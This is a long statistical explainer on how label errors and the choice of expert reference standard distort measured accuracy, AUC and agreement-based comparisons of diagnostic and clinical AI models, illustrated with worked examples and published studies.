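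The effect of label error on measured performance depends on prevalence, because the labels' predictive values do. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated labels that a language model might extract from radiology reports, with 10,000 cases in each data set. They scored a perfect diagnostic model against labels that caught every true positive but had a specificity of only 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, the labels included 1,000 true positives and 900 false positives, so the perfect model's measured sensitivity was 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but that specificity would yield 69%.) At a prevalence of 90%, labels that missed 10% of positives reduced the perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%.

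When a condition is rare, a few false alarms by the annotator distort measured sensitivity more than many misses do. Label error also makes measured sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence, although these measures are popular because they normally don't. The same model, scored against labels from an equally careful annotator, can appear less sensitive at a hospital where the condition is less common.

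### AUC

The AUC is based on pairs of one positive and one negative case, but an evaluator who has only labels must pair a case labelled positive with one labelled negative. The example has 210 × 790 = 165,900 such pairs, which fall into four kinds depending on whether each of the two labels is correct.

| Labels in the pair | Number of pairs | Chance that the case labelled positive scores higher |
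|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 170 × 760 = 129,200 | the true AUC |
| **Only the positive label right** | 170 × 30 = 5,100 | 0.5 |
| **Only the negative label right** | 40 × 760 = 30,400 | 0.5 |
| **Both wrong** | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 1 − the true AUC |

When only one label in a pair is wrong, both cases belong to the same true class. If errors are independent, the mislabelled case is no different from others of its class, so either case is equally likely to have the higher score. When both labels are wrong, they are swapped, so a good model usually gives the higher score to the case labelled negative.

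The four kinds make up PPV × NPV, PPV × (1 − NPV), (1 − PPV) × NPV and (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) of all pairs. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

measured AUC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1)(true AUC − 0.5)

In the example, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.771. A perfect model therefore has a measured AUC of 0.886, and a model with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of 0.847.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, using slightly different notation based on the shares of wrong labels among the positive and the negative labels. They focused mainly on training, but the equation applies equally to a test set. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), a paper on language models, also derives the effect of random label errors by sampling pairs.

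AUC doesn't normally depend on prevalence, but it does when the labels contain errors. If only 5% of segments were positive, the same annotator's PPV would fall to 0.47, and a perfect model would have a measured AUC of 0.73. The model's measured accuracy would be 94.5%, slightly higher than the 93% at a prevalence of 20%.

Menon and colleagues also showed that independent errors do not change which of two models has the higher expected AUC, because the formula reduces every model's lead over 0.5 by the same factor. The same is true of balanced error, the average of a model's error rates on the two classes, but not of accuracy. Suppose an annotator misses 40% of the 200 positives at random and never raises a false alarm. A model with 95% sensitivity and 93% specificity has a true accuracy of 93.4% but a measured accuracy of 86.2%. A second model, with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, has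 a true accuracy of 91.2% but a measured accuracy of 89.6%. The worse model scores higher partly because it calls more of the missed positives negative, which agrees with the annotator's wrong labels. A developer comparing models on doubtful labels is therefore safer with the AUC, provided that the errors are independent.

### Simulations and a sepsis trial

In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated label error with 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative patients. They started with correct labels, switched some at random and remeasured the test's performance, repeating this 100 times at each error rate. In one example, with 5% of labels wrong, the AUC of a good test fell from 0.977 to 0.940, its sensitivity from 97.0% to 92.9% and its specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%. The formula predicts an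 AUC of 0.929, which is within the simulation's 95% confidence interval of 0.910 to 0.971. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect test had a measured AUC of about 0.90, as the formula predicts.

Small losses matter most when the required score is very high. McHugh and colleagues calculate that if a trial requires 99% sensitivity and 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect test will fail with a probability above 99.999%. That probability depends on the size of the trial, and with only 100 positive labels, a perfect test would still pass about 4% of the time.

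McHugh and colleagues then used data from a real trial of a blood test that distinguishes sepsis from inflammation without infection in 447 intensive-care patients. Three experts had diagnosed each patient from case records. In 290 patients, all three agreed with one another and with the doctors at the hospital, and the test's AUC in this group was 0.887. McHugh and colleagues treated these 290 diagnoses as correct. They estimated error rates for other groups from the experts' disagreements, then switched some of the 290 diagnoses at random to match those rates.

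| Group | Estimated label error | AUC predicted by the simulation | AUC observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **410 patients with a majority diagnosis** | 4.8% | 0.839 | 0.852 |
| **All 447 patients** | 7.5% | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| **Patients with pneumonia or a similar infection** | 14.4% | 0.679 | 0.67 |

The predictions are close, and McHugh and colleagues take them as support for the idea that the test worked equally well in every group and only the labels got worse. But patients on whom experts disagree may also be harder for a blood test to classify, which would lower the AUC in the same groups. They respond that the test did about as well in pneumonia patients on whom the panel was unanimous, with an AUC of 0.87. There were only 45 of these patients, nearly all with sepsis, and the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.00. Two of the three researchers also worked for Immunexpress, which developed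 the test. The trial shows that label error could explain the lower scores, but it can't rule out that the test itself did worse.

### Errors near the boundary

Annotators tend to miss faint positives rather than clear ones, which makes the measured AUC much higher than it would be if their errors were random. In the example of 1,000 segments, suppose that the 30 positives the annotator misses are the 30 that a perfect model scores lowest, and that the 40 false alarms are the 40 negatives that it scores highest. The 170 correctly labelled positives then all score higher than the 30 missed ones, and the 40 false alarms all score higher than the other 760 negatives. Every pair with one wrong label therefore counts as correctly ranked, compared with half of them when errors are random. Only the 1,200 pairs with two wrong labels count as incorrectly ranked, so the measured AUC is 1 − 1,200/165,900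 = 0.993, compared with 0.886 for random errors.

If the 70 errors instead fell on the clearest cases, perhaps because the annotator clicked the wrong button, every pair with a wrong label would count against the model and its AUC would be 0.78. The model's accuracy against the labels is 93% in all three situations. The number of label errors therefore determines a perfect model's accuracy but not its AUC.

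An annotator whose only fault is strictness does not lower a perfect model's AUC. If the annotator misses the 30 faintest positives but labels no negatives as positive, every case labelled positive still scores higher than every case labelled negative, so the measured AUC is 1. Jing and colleagues concluded that experts reading EEGs differ mostly in their thresholds, so the formula for independent errors probably overstates the loss of AUC for EEG labels.

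Boundary errors can also mislead a developer who chooses the threshold that agrees best with the labels. With the 70 errors at the boundary, that threshold classifies 240 segments as positive, including all 40 false alarms. Measured accuracy rises from 93% to 97%, but the model now misclassifies 40 segments that it classified correctly at its original threshold.

### Shared errors

Label error can also inflate a model's measured performance. If a model reproduces the labels of an annotator who is wrong 10% of the time, and the evaluator uses those labels as the reference standard, the model's measured accuracy is 100% although its true accuracy is 90%.

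Counting errors shows where the balance lies. When the model and the label are both wrong, they match, and the evaluator sees no mistake. A shared error therefore disappears twice from the count, once as the model's error and once as the label's:

apparent mistakes = model errors + label errors − 2 × shared errors

Label errors raise measured accuracy if the model repeats more than half of them, and lower it if the model repeats fewer. If label errors are independent of the model's own errors and equally common in both classes, a 95% accurate model repeats only 5% of them, so they lower the measured accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time.

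*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) compares the effects of independent and shared errors on a classifier with a true accuracy of 80%, scored against labels that are 90% accurate. In 1,000 cases, the classifier makes 200 errors and the labels contain 100. If the errors are independent, 20 are shared and the classifier's measured accuracy is 74%. If the classifier repeats all 100 label errors, its measured accuracy is 90%. Foody also simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss, scored against 70% accurate labels whose errors it shared. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, should have been 0 but came out as high as 0.65. The same arithmetic as in the first example gives this classifier a measured accuracy of 80%.

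McHugh and colleagues mention that shared errors can inflate a score, but they describe this as rare and don't simulate it. It may be rare for a blood test, which measures something the doctors on the panel didn't see. Shared errors are more likely in a classifier that has learned the annotators' consistent mistakes from their labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers often train chest X-ray models on public data sets and test them only against the automated labels of those same data sets.

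The clearest measurement is in *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026), which tested a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. The study scored the same predictions for 76 scans against two sets of reference outlines, using the Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against outlines from a second model that had learned from many of the same expert outlines. Because the predictions were identical, only the reference standard can explain the difference. The second reference came from a model, so the result does not show how many errors a classifier shares with a human annotator.

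Even without shared training data, a model and an expert may make the same mistakes because they use the same image. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image that the model received. If a lesion doesn't show up on an X-ray, both miss it, and the model's answer is counted as correct. One family of commercial software had a sensitivity of 92.3% when two people reading the same X-rays supplied the labels. Its sensitivity was 47.9% in another study, where specialists labelled the teeth from three-dimensional scans without seeing the software's answers. The two studies also differed in their patients and design, so shared errors may account for only part of the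 gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary stress that the bias could also make a model's measured performance too low, because the model might detect signs in an X-ray that the experts overlook.

Shared errors can also distort studies of people who work with AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* by Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a classifier trained on a public data set's labels. When the researchers scored the students against labels from the same data set, the classifier's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A student who accepted one of the classifier's misses would have been marked correct wherever the data set contained the same miss. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the X-rays again. On the 27 images that this panel considered clear, accuracy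 rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of shared errors, since the second comparison used fewer and easier images, and the panel's agreement before discussion was poor (kappa 0.38 on whether arthritis was present).

Label error is most likely to bias a comparison between two models when only one of them shares the annotators' errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference standard usually had a limited effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with those of the reference standard and the other's were not. This could easily happen when a hospital compares a model trained on its own cardiologists' labels with one trained elsewhere.

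### Correcting a score for label error

If errors are independent and the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are known, an evaluator can calculate the model's true performance from its measured performance. On the same 1,000 segments, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% classifies 240 as positive. These include 140 of the 210 segments the annotator labeled positive, so the model's measured sensitivity is 67%.

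To correct this, the evaluator first estimates the number of truly positive segments, *T*. The annotator should produce 0.85*T* correct positive labels and 0.05(1,000 − *T*) false ones. These add up to 210, so *T* is 200. The evaluator then does the same for the 240 segments that the model called positive, of which the annotator labelled 140 positive. If *x* of the 240 are truly positive, then 0.85*x* + 0.05(240 − *x*) = 140, so *x* is 160. The corrected sensitivity is 160 of 200, or 80%. The other 80 positive calls were false alarms among 800 negatives, so the corrected specificity is 90%. Both match the model's true values.

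*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this method, which it attributes to Staquet and colleagues. The method worked well in simulations with independent errors, but at a prevalence below 10% or above 90% it could give impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%. The paper also applied it to a study of 261 patients that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsy. Using earlier estimates of the biopsy's sensitivity (74%) and specificity (91%), the correction raised the estimate of the cell test's sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

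That result depends heavily on the figures for the biopsy. If its specificity were 95% instead of 91%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%. The result also depends on using the right equations. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tried a method they attribute to Brenner, which moved the sensitivity in the opposite direction, to 50%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* argues that they probably misread Brenner's equations. The algebra supports this, because those equations start from a test's true sensitivity and calculate what would be measured against an imperfect standard.

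The annotator's error rates ideally come from a study that compared the annotator with a better reference standard, but cardiologists have no such standard for dispersion. Agreement between annotators can replace such a study only under strong assumptions. If two annotators are each right with probability *a* in both classes, and their errors are independent, they agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of cases, so an evaluator can calculate *a* from their agreement rate. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, extends this reasoning to more classes. Its method requires that all annotators have the same symmetric pattern of errors, that their errors are independent and that the true share of each class is known. Experts with different thresholds violate the first condition, and shared training may well make their errors correlated. If two annotators always make the same mistakes,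 they agree perfectly, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero.

The correction also fails when the model shares the annotator's errors. In the example, the model makes 120 errors and the annotator makes 70. The model's true accuracy is 88% and its true sensitivity is 80%, but the measured values depend on how many errors they share.

| Shared errors | Measured accuracy | Measured sensitivity | "Corrected" sensitivity |
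|---|---|---|---|
| **10 (independent)** | 83% | 67% | 80% |
| **40 (20 misses, 20 false alarms)** | 89% | 81% | 99% |
| **70 (all label errors)** | 95% | 95% | 118% |

With 70 shared errors, the impossible result at least shows that something is wrong. The case with 40 is more dangerous because the correction changes an almost correct sensitivity to a false but believable 99%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found that the method performed poorly when errors were correlated, and suggest latent-class models, which estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests together.

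More elaborate statistical methods still require assumptions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimated how often a program that detects cell nuclei would agree with a new, qualified reader, without trying to recover the truth. The program agreed with five existing readers about 55% of the time. The estimate for a new reader ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on assumptions such as how closely the program's errors were related to the readers'.

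Without assuming that model errors and label errors are independent, an evaluator can still calculate a range for a model's true accuracy. The model may share anywhere from none to all of the label errors, so its true accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy by at most the labels' error rate. If a model's measured accuracy is 89% on labels that are 93% accurate, its true accuracy is between 82% and 96%.

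## Is agreement between experts a ceiling on what a model can score?

A model can agree with an expert more often than experts agree with each other, although researchers often claim that it cannot. If two cardiologists give the same label to 75% of electrograms, a model that also gives that label on those electrograms, and matches each cardiologist on half of the rest, agrees with each of them 87.5% of the time.

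A perfect model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two experts each label 85% of cases correctly, with independent errors. Both are right in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. A perfect model would agree with either expert on 85% of cases. Its agreement rate is higher because it is reduced by one person's mistakes instead of two people's.

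A model doesn't have to be perfect to agree with an expert more often than the experts agree with each other. Under the same assumptions, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with either expert on 78% of cases, and a model that is right 80% of the time agrees on 71%. As long as all errors are independent, a model's agreement with either expert exceeds the experts' agreement with each other exactly when the model is more accurate than they are.

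The two experts agree on 74.5% of cases, so a model's average agreement with them can't exceed 87.25%. Wherever they disagree, any answer contradicts one of them, which limits the average to 74.5% plus half of the remaining 25.5%. An exact copy of one expert reaches this limit because it matches that expert every time and the other 74.5% of the time. The perfect model averages only 85%, so the copy scores higher even though it is wrong in 15% of cases.

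### Systems and simulations that beat agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked in language processing research for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can score. They found six explicit statements of the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find one either. The search did find six papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and identifying heart attacks in health records. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

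Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look because most of the papers measured systems by F1, while researchers commonly measure agreement between experts by kappa. F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. It nearly equals kappa when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but the two can differ widely in a yes-or-no task. If half of all cases are positive, the two 85% accurate experts have an F1 of 0.745 against each other but a kappa of only 0.49. A system could therefore have an F1 above their kappa while agreeing with them less than they agree with each other.

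Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for people and models. They simulated two annotators whose labels were partly random, with a positive label more likely when one variable was higher. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training cases and all 100 test cases. Over 100 runs, a simple model trained on these labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one.

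Richie and colleagues then varied four things: how much the annotators differed in strictness, how random their labels were, whether the model's own answers were random, and how much the annotators relied on a second variable hidden from the model. The model's score exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Differences in strictness increased the model's advantage because it learned a threshold between the two annotators' thresholds. All eight failures involved the hidden variable, and in seven of them the model's answers were also random. A clinical model has the same hidden-variable problem if its annotators knew the patient's history but it receives only the signal. The researchers chose the range of the hidden variable to produce both outcomes, so 46 out of 54 isn't an estimate of how often real models exceed annotator agreement.

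The simulations may also explain why the claim is so popular. Runs with higher agreement between annotators tended to have higher model scores, so low agreement predicts a low score even though it doesn't cap it. *SemClinBr*, a paper about annotated clinical notes in Portuguese, quotes a similar view from Roberts and colleagues, who regarded agreement as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is". Mistaking agreement for a limit can lead researchers to pay for new annotations they may not need. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected new word-similarity ratings because models had reached the annotators' agreement on the existing ones.

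### The limits that do exist

When errors are independent, no model's expected measured accuracy can exceed the accuracy of the labels. For AUC, the limit is the average of the labels' positive and negative predictive values. Better labels raise this limit even if the experts agree no more than before. For example, a majority vote of three independent experts who are each 85% accurate is right 93.9% of the time, although any two of them agree on 74.5% of cases.

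The other limit comes from information missing from the recording. Suppose 100 segments look identical, and 80 of them come from tissue that helps sustain the fibrillation. Anyone who sees only the segments does best by answering "yes" to all of them, and is then wrong about 20. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with a given input is called the Bayes error. If *η* is the probability that a case with a particular input is positive, then

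Bayes error = average of min(*η*, 1 − *η*) over all cases

For example, if 600 of 1,000 segments are clear-cut, 300 have an *η* of 0.9 and 100 have an *η* of 0.6, the best possible classifier makes about 0 + 30 + 40 = 70 errors, a Bayes error of 7%. More training data or a larger model can't reduce this error, but a richer input, such as a longer recording, might.

### Estimating the Bayes error from annotators' votes

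Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error from soft labels. A soft label can be the share of annotators who chose the positive class. If four of five annotators call a segment positive, its soft label is 0.8 and the minority share is 0.2. The estimate is the average minority share across all segments. The calculation uses only the votes, so a hospital can do it without releasing patient recordings.

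With few annotators, the estimate is too low on average. A single annotator can't be in a minority, so the estimate is always zero. If *η* is 0.5 for every segment, the Bayes error is 50%, but five annotators will often split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance, and the estimate averages only 31%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too high on average, and that the bias shrinks faster for clear cases than for cases near *η* = 0.5 as annotators are added. For a set of 10,000 everyday photographs with about 50 votes each, the paper calculates a bias of at most 0.3 percentage points. Clinical data sets rarely have that many votes per case.

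The estimated minimum error can also be too high. Ishida and colleagues found that an image classifier's error on the same photographs was lower than the estimate in all four versions of the task. This was probably because the roughly 50 annotators had to choose among ten classes using only tiny, blurred versions of the photographs. The original labels came from an easier process, in which people only removed wrong images from the search results for each class. When the researchers scored the classifier against labels drawn from the annotators' votes, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

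A more basic problem for clinical labels is that experts' votes estimate the probability of a randomly chosen expert's label, not of the patient's true state. They therefore show how well a model could predict that expert's label, which can be easier or harder than predicting the true state. If all five cardiologists share a mistaken habit, they vote unanimously and the estimated error is zero. If they differ only in strictness, they split on borderline segments even when the signal contains enough information to determine the true state.

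Ushio and colleagues propose correcting distorted soft labels with isotonic calibration, which requires one additional label per case, drawn from the true class probabilities. The method sorts the cases by soft label and finds the non-decreasing series of probabilities that best fits the additional labels. With enough cases, the resulting estimate approaches the Bayes error if the soft labels rank the cases correctly. Other kinds of calibration can fail badly. For example, if half of all cases are positive and the classes are perfectly separable, a soft label of 0.5 for every case is well calibrated, but it gives an estimate of 50% when the Bayes error is zero. The correction can't be applied to dispersion because the additional labels it requires don't exist.

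### Showing that a model is better than experts

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use agreement alone to test whether a model is more accurate than its annotators when the correct labels are unknown. They calculate the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is more accurate.

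The annotators' maximum follows from the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about a case, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible, because annotators tend to be right about the same easy cases and wrong about the same hard ones, according to the version of the paper published in 2023. The two annotators' agreement is then at least the product of their accuracies, so if they are equally accurate,

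annotator accuracy ≤ √(agreement)

For the experts who agree on 74.5% of cases, the maximum is 86.3%, close to their true accuracy of 85%. With more annotators, Xu and colleagues average the agreement over all pairs. This version is approximate, and its maximum can be too low if the annotators differ widely in skill. For example, a perfect annotator and one who guesses agree half the time, which gives a maximum of 71%, below their average accuracy of 75%. A stricter version also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. Its maximum holds in such cases but is much higher when there are few annotators.

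The model's rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote, is a lower bound on its true accuracy. This also assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. In a yes-or-no task, that means the model repeats at most half of the label errors. If it repeats more than half, its measured accuracy will be higher than its true accuracy. A model trained on the same experts' labels could easily violate this assumption.

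Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two sets of 100 computer-generated pictures, and both held. Ten online workers named the most common colour in each picture of one set, and ten named the most common shape in each picture of the other. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But these models were trained on other generated pictures, presumably with correct labels, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes.

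Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published language models. In one task, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators' maximum accuracy was 87.9%, and the best model agreed with their combined label on 91.9% of 10,000 test cases. They calculated, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the model was more accurate than the average annotator. That confidence figure accounts only for sampling error. If the model repeated too many of the annotators' mistakes, the conclusion could be wrong however many test cases there were, and this task has no independent source of correct answers to check it against.

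The method can also miss models that are more accurate than the experts. For three independent experts who are each 85% accurate, the maximum is 86.3%. A model that is right 90% of the time would match their majority vote on only 85.1% of cases, so it would fail the test. A perfect model would pass, but it would need roughly 800 test cases to reach 95% confidence.

A convincing clinical test would therefore need several experts to label many cases independently, and a model that could not have learned those experts' mistakes. Xu and colleagues also recommend getting a few true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions. These requirements also matter for dispersion software such as VX1, which its developers tested against 28 physicians. If no one can obtain true labels, high agreement doesn't show that a program is better than the doctors.

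### When there is no fact beyond expert judgement

The argument against the ceiling assumes a true answer that experts sometimes miss, but a model can also exceed the experts' agreement with each other when the class is only a matter of expert opinion. Suppose 80% of experts would give one answer to each case and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen experts would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of cases, while a model that always gives the more popular answer would agree with a random expert on 80%. The model scores higher because it gives the popular answer more consistently than any of the experts, even if it has no information they lack. The same thing happened in the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, which had no true class.

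In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) divide cases into easy ones, on which annotators agree, and hard ones, on which annotators effectively toss a coin. They argue that hard cases don't allow a fair comparison between models, because existing theory can't determine the correct label. Annotators also agree on some hard cases by chance. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 cases and use both labels equally often, about 100 of those agreements are probably due to chance, and the number could plausibly be as high as 125. Two equally good models could then differ by up to 35 "correct" answers through luck.

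Beigman Klebanov and Beigman limit this argument to classes that depend on a theory still in development. They write that for medical conditions, a true label presumably exists even in the hardest cases. Dispersion falls between these two kinds of class. A piece of tissue either helps sustain the fibrillation or doesn't, even if no one can find out which. But whether an untidy run of signals counts as "dispersed" depends partly on where cardiologists draw the line, and a model can do no better on that question than give the typical cardiologist's answer.

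A model trained to imitate experts' predictions may be valuable. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Goldberg in which such a model predicted better than the experts did, probably because it applied their own rules more consistently. But researchers could show this only because they could check the predictions against something other than expert opinion.

### Certainty in the reference labels

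Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue that low agreement makes experts and much weaker models look alike. They reason that if three out of five radiologists report a finding, another radiologist has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, and someone who guesses has a 50% chance. If all five agree, another radiologist should match them nearly every time, but someone who guesses would still match them only half the time.

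They tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public data set. The majority vote of five radiologists was the reference standard, and three other radiologists and three general-purpose AI models were scored against it. The other radiologists' average accuracy was 63% where the five split 3–2 and 95% where they were unanimous. The table gives accuracy for two of the findings, with Google's Gemini 3 as the model.

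| Vote of the five radiologists | Support devices: radiologists | Support devices: Gemini 3 | Enlarged heart: radiologists | Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3–2** | 67% | 62% | 66% | 63% |
| **4–1** | 90% | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| **5–0** | 98% | 72% | 98% | 91% |
| **All X-rays** | 93% | 72% | 81% | 75% |

The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, fit the argument well. The model was only five points behind the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays but 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. The results for enlarged hearts are weaker evidence. Elangovan and colleagues emphasise that the model's F1 was almost equal to the radiologists' overall (0.66 against 0.68) but only half theirs on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 against 0.70). But only about six of those 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few errors could account for much of the gap.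 The gap in accuracy was nearly the same on the unanimous X-rays as overall.

Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammograms from Germany, but that analysis adds little because they had no separate radiologist to score. Instead, they scored one label picked at random from those used to set the reference standard. That label was bound to match the standard every time the two original readers agreed, and about two-thirds of the time when a third label had broken a tie.

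They also respond to Richie and colleagues, arguing that when labels are this uncertain, a model could outscore people by chance. But chance doesn't explain the simulations, where the model's lead was consistent over 100 runs. Low agreement also doesn't limit models and experts to the same score. If 60% of all radiologists would report a finding, a majority of five will report it 68% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer therefore scores 68%, while another radiologist scores about 54%. The model's lead would be real, but it would come from predicting the vote, so the score couldn't show whether the model could read X-rays well.

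Elangovan and colleagues recommend that developers report results separately for each level of agreement whenever the overall score is below 80%. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and part of its justification is a miscalculation. They give a guesser a 2% chance of scoring at least 80% on 30 cases, but 2% is the chance of scoring at least 70%. The chance of scoring at least 80% is below 0.1%. Separate results are useful at any overall score, because a large gap on unanimous cases is hard to attribute to the labels. But these results can't show whether a model is better than experts on the disputed cases.

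## How does the choice of reference standard change the result?

When several experts label the same cases, an evaluator has to combine their answers into one label per case. The rule used to combine them can change the same model's score by ten percentage points. For example, if the experts are independent and each is 85% accurate, as in the last section, a model that is right 90% of the time would match a single expert on 78% of cases and the majority of five experts on 88%.

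Studies vary widely in how they combine experts' judgments into a reference standard. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 318 studies that tested a diagnostic method or model against a panel of experts. In 33% of them, the experts judged each case separately and a rule combined their answers. In 27%, they discussed every case. In 11%, they discussed only the cases on which they disagreed, and in 8%, another expert broke ties. The other 21% didn't make their procedure clear, so readers can't know which errors to expect in the labels.

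### One reader

Using a single reader requires only one reading per case, but all of the reader's slips, habits and personal threshold go into the reference standard, with no second opinion from which to estimate them.

Better information can partly make up for relying on one annotator. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) used children's X-rays to test software made for adults. One radiologist with ten years' experience supplied the reference labels, using CT scans, laboratory results and the patients' histories where they were available. A CT scan can reveal a mistake that ten more readers of the same X-ray would repeat, but it doesn't change how much evidence the radiologist requires before calling a finding present.

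### Majority vote

If each expert is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.85, this is 0.614 + 0.325 = 93.9%. For a majority of five, it is 97.3%. Voting removes most random slips and moves the threshold towards the middle expert's.

These gains depend on the experts making their mistakes on different cases. The table compares three situations in which each expert is right 85% of the time overall.

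| Cases | One expert | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All equally hard** | 85% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| **70% clear, 30% a coin toss** | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| **75% clear, 25% that each expert gets right 40% of the time** | 85% | 83.8% | 82.9% |

In the second row, the experts are always right about the clear cases and guess on the ambiguous ones, so adding experts doesn't make the majority vote more accurate. In the third row, the harder cases have a feature that misleads most experts. The majority is then wrong more often than one expert would be, and a larger panel is wrong even more often. Two experts agree on 74.5% of cases in the first row, 85% in the second and 88% in the third, so the panels that agree most gain least from voting.

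A majority vote of three readers normally requires three readings per case, but evaluators can get the same labels with fewer. If the first two readers agree, the third can't change the result, so a third reading is needed only when they disagree. Independent experts who are each 85% accurate disagree on 25.5% of cases, which brings the average to about 2.3 readings per case. The labels stay the same only if the third reader doesn't know how the first two voted.

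Votes among more than two classes need an extra rule for cases without a majority. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) had three radiologists sort X-rays into five categories, from normal (1) to critical (5), and used the average when all three differed. Ratings of normal (1), clinically irrelevant (2) and critical (5) would average 2.7, which is closest to clinically relevant (3), a category none of the radiologists chose.

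Majority voting also corrects few misses. If three readers each independently find 60% of fractures, a majority finds only 65% of them, while at least one reader finds 94%. An evaluator can therefore count a case as positive when any reader does, but this rule also includes every reader's false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture in 2% of healthy patients, the rule mislabels about 6% of them as positive. Among 1,000 X-rays with 50 fractures, it would produce about 47 correct positive labels and 56 false ones, so it is suitable only where readers almost never report a finding that isn't there.

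### Discussion and adjudication

Experts who discuss their disagreements can point out something the others overlooked. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether such discussion makes labels more reproducible. They collected 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India and divided nine radiologists into two groups. Three radiologists from each group read each X-ray alone, giving it six independent readings. Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements online, anonymously, in up to two rounds. The two panels never communicated.

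Duggan and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two panels agreed under each rule. They had no independent source of correct answers and didn't score an AI model.

| Finding | One reader | Majority vote | Any positive | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung)** | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| **Enlarged heart** | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
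| **Oedema (fluid in the lung)** | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
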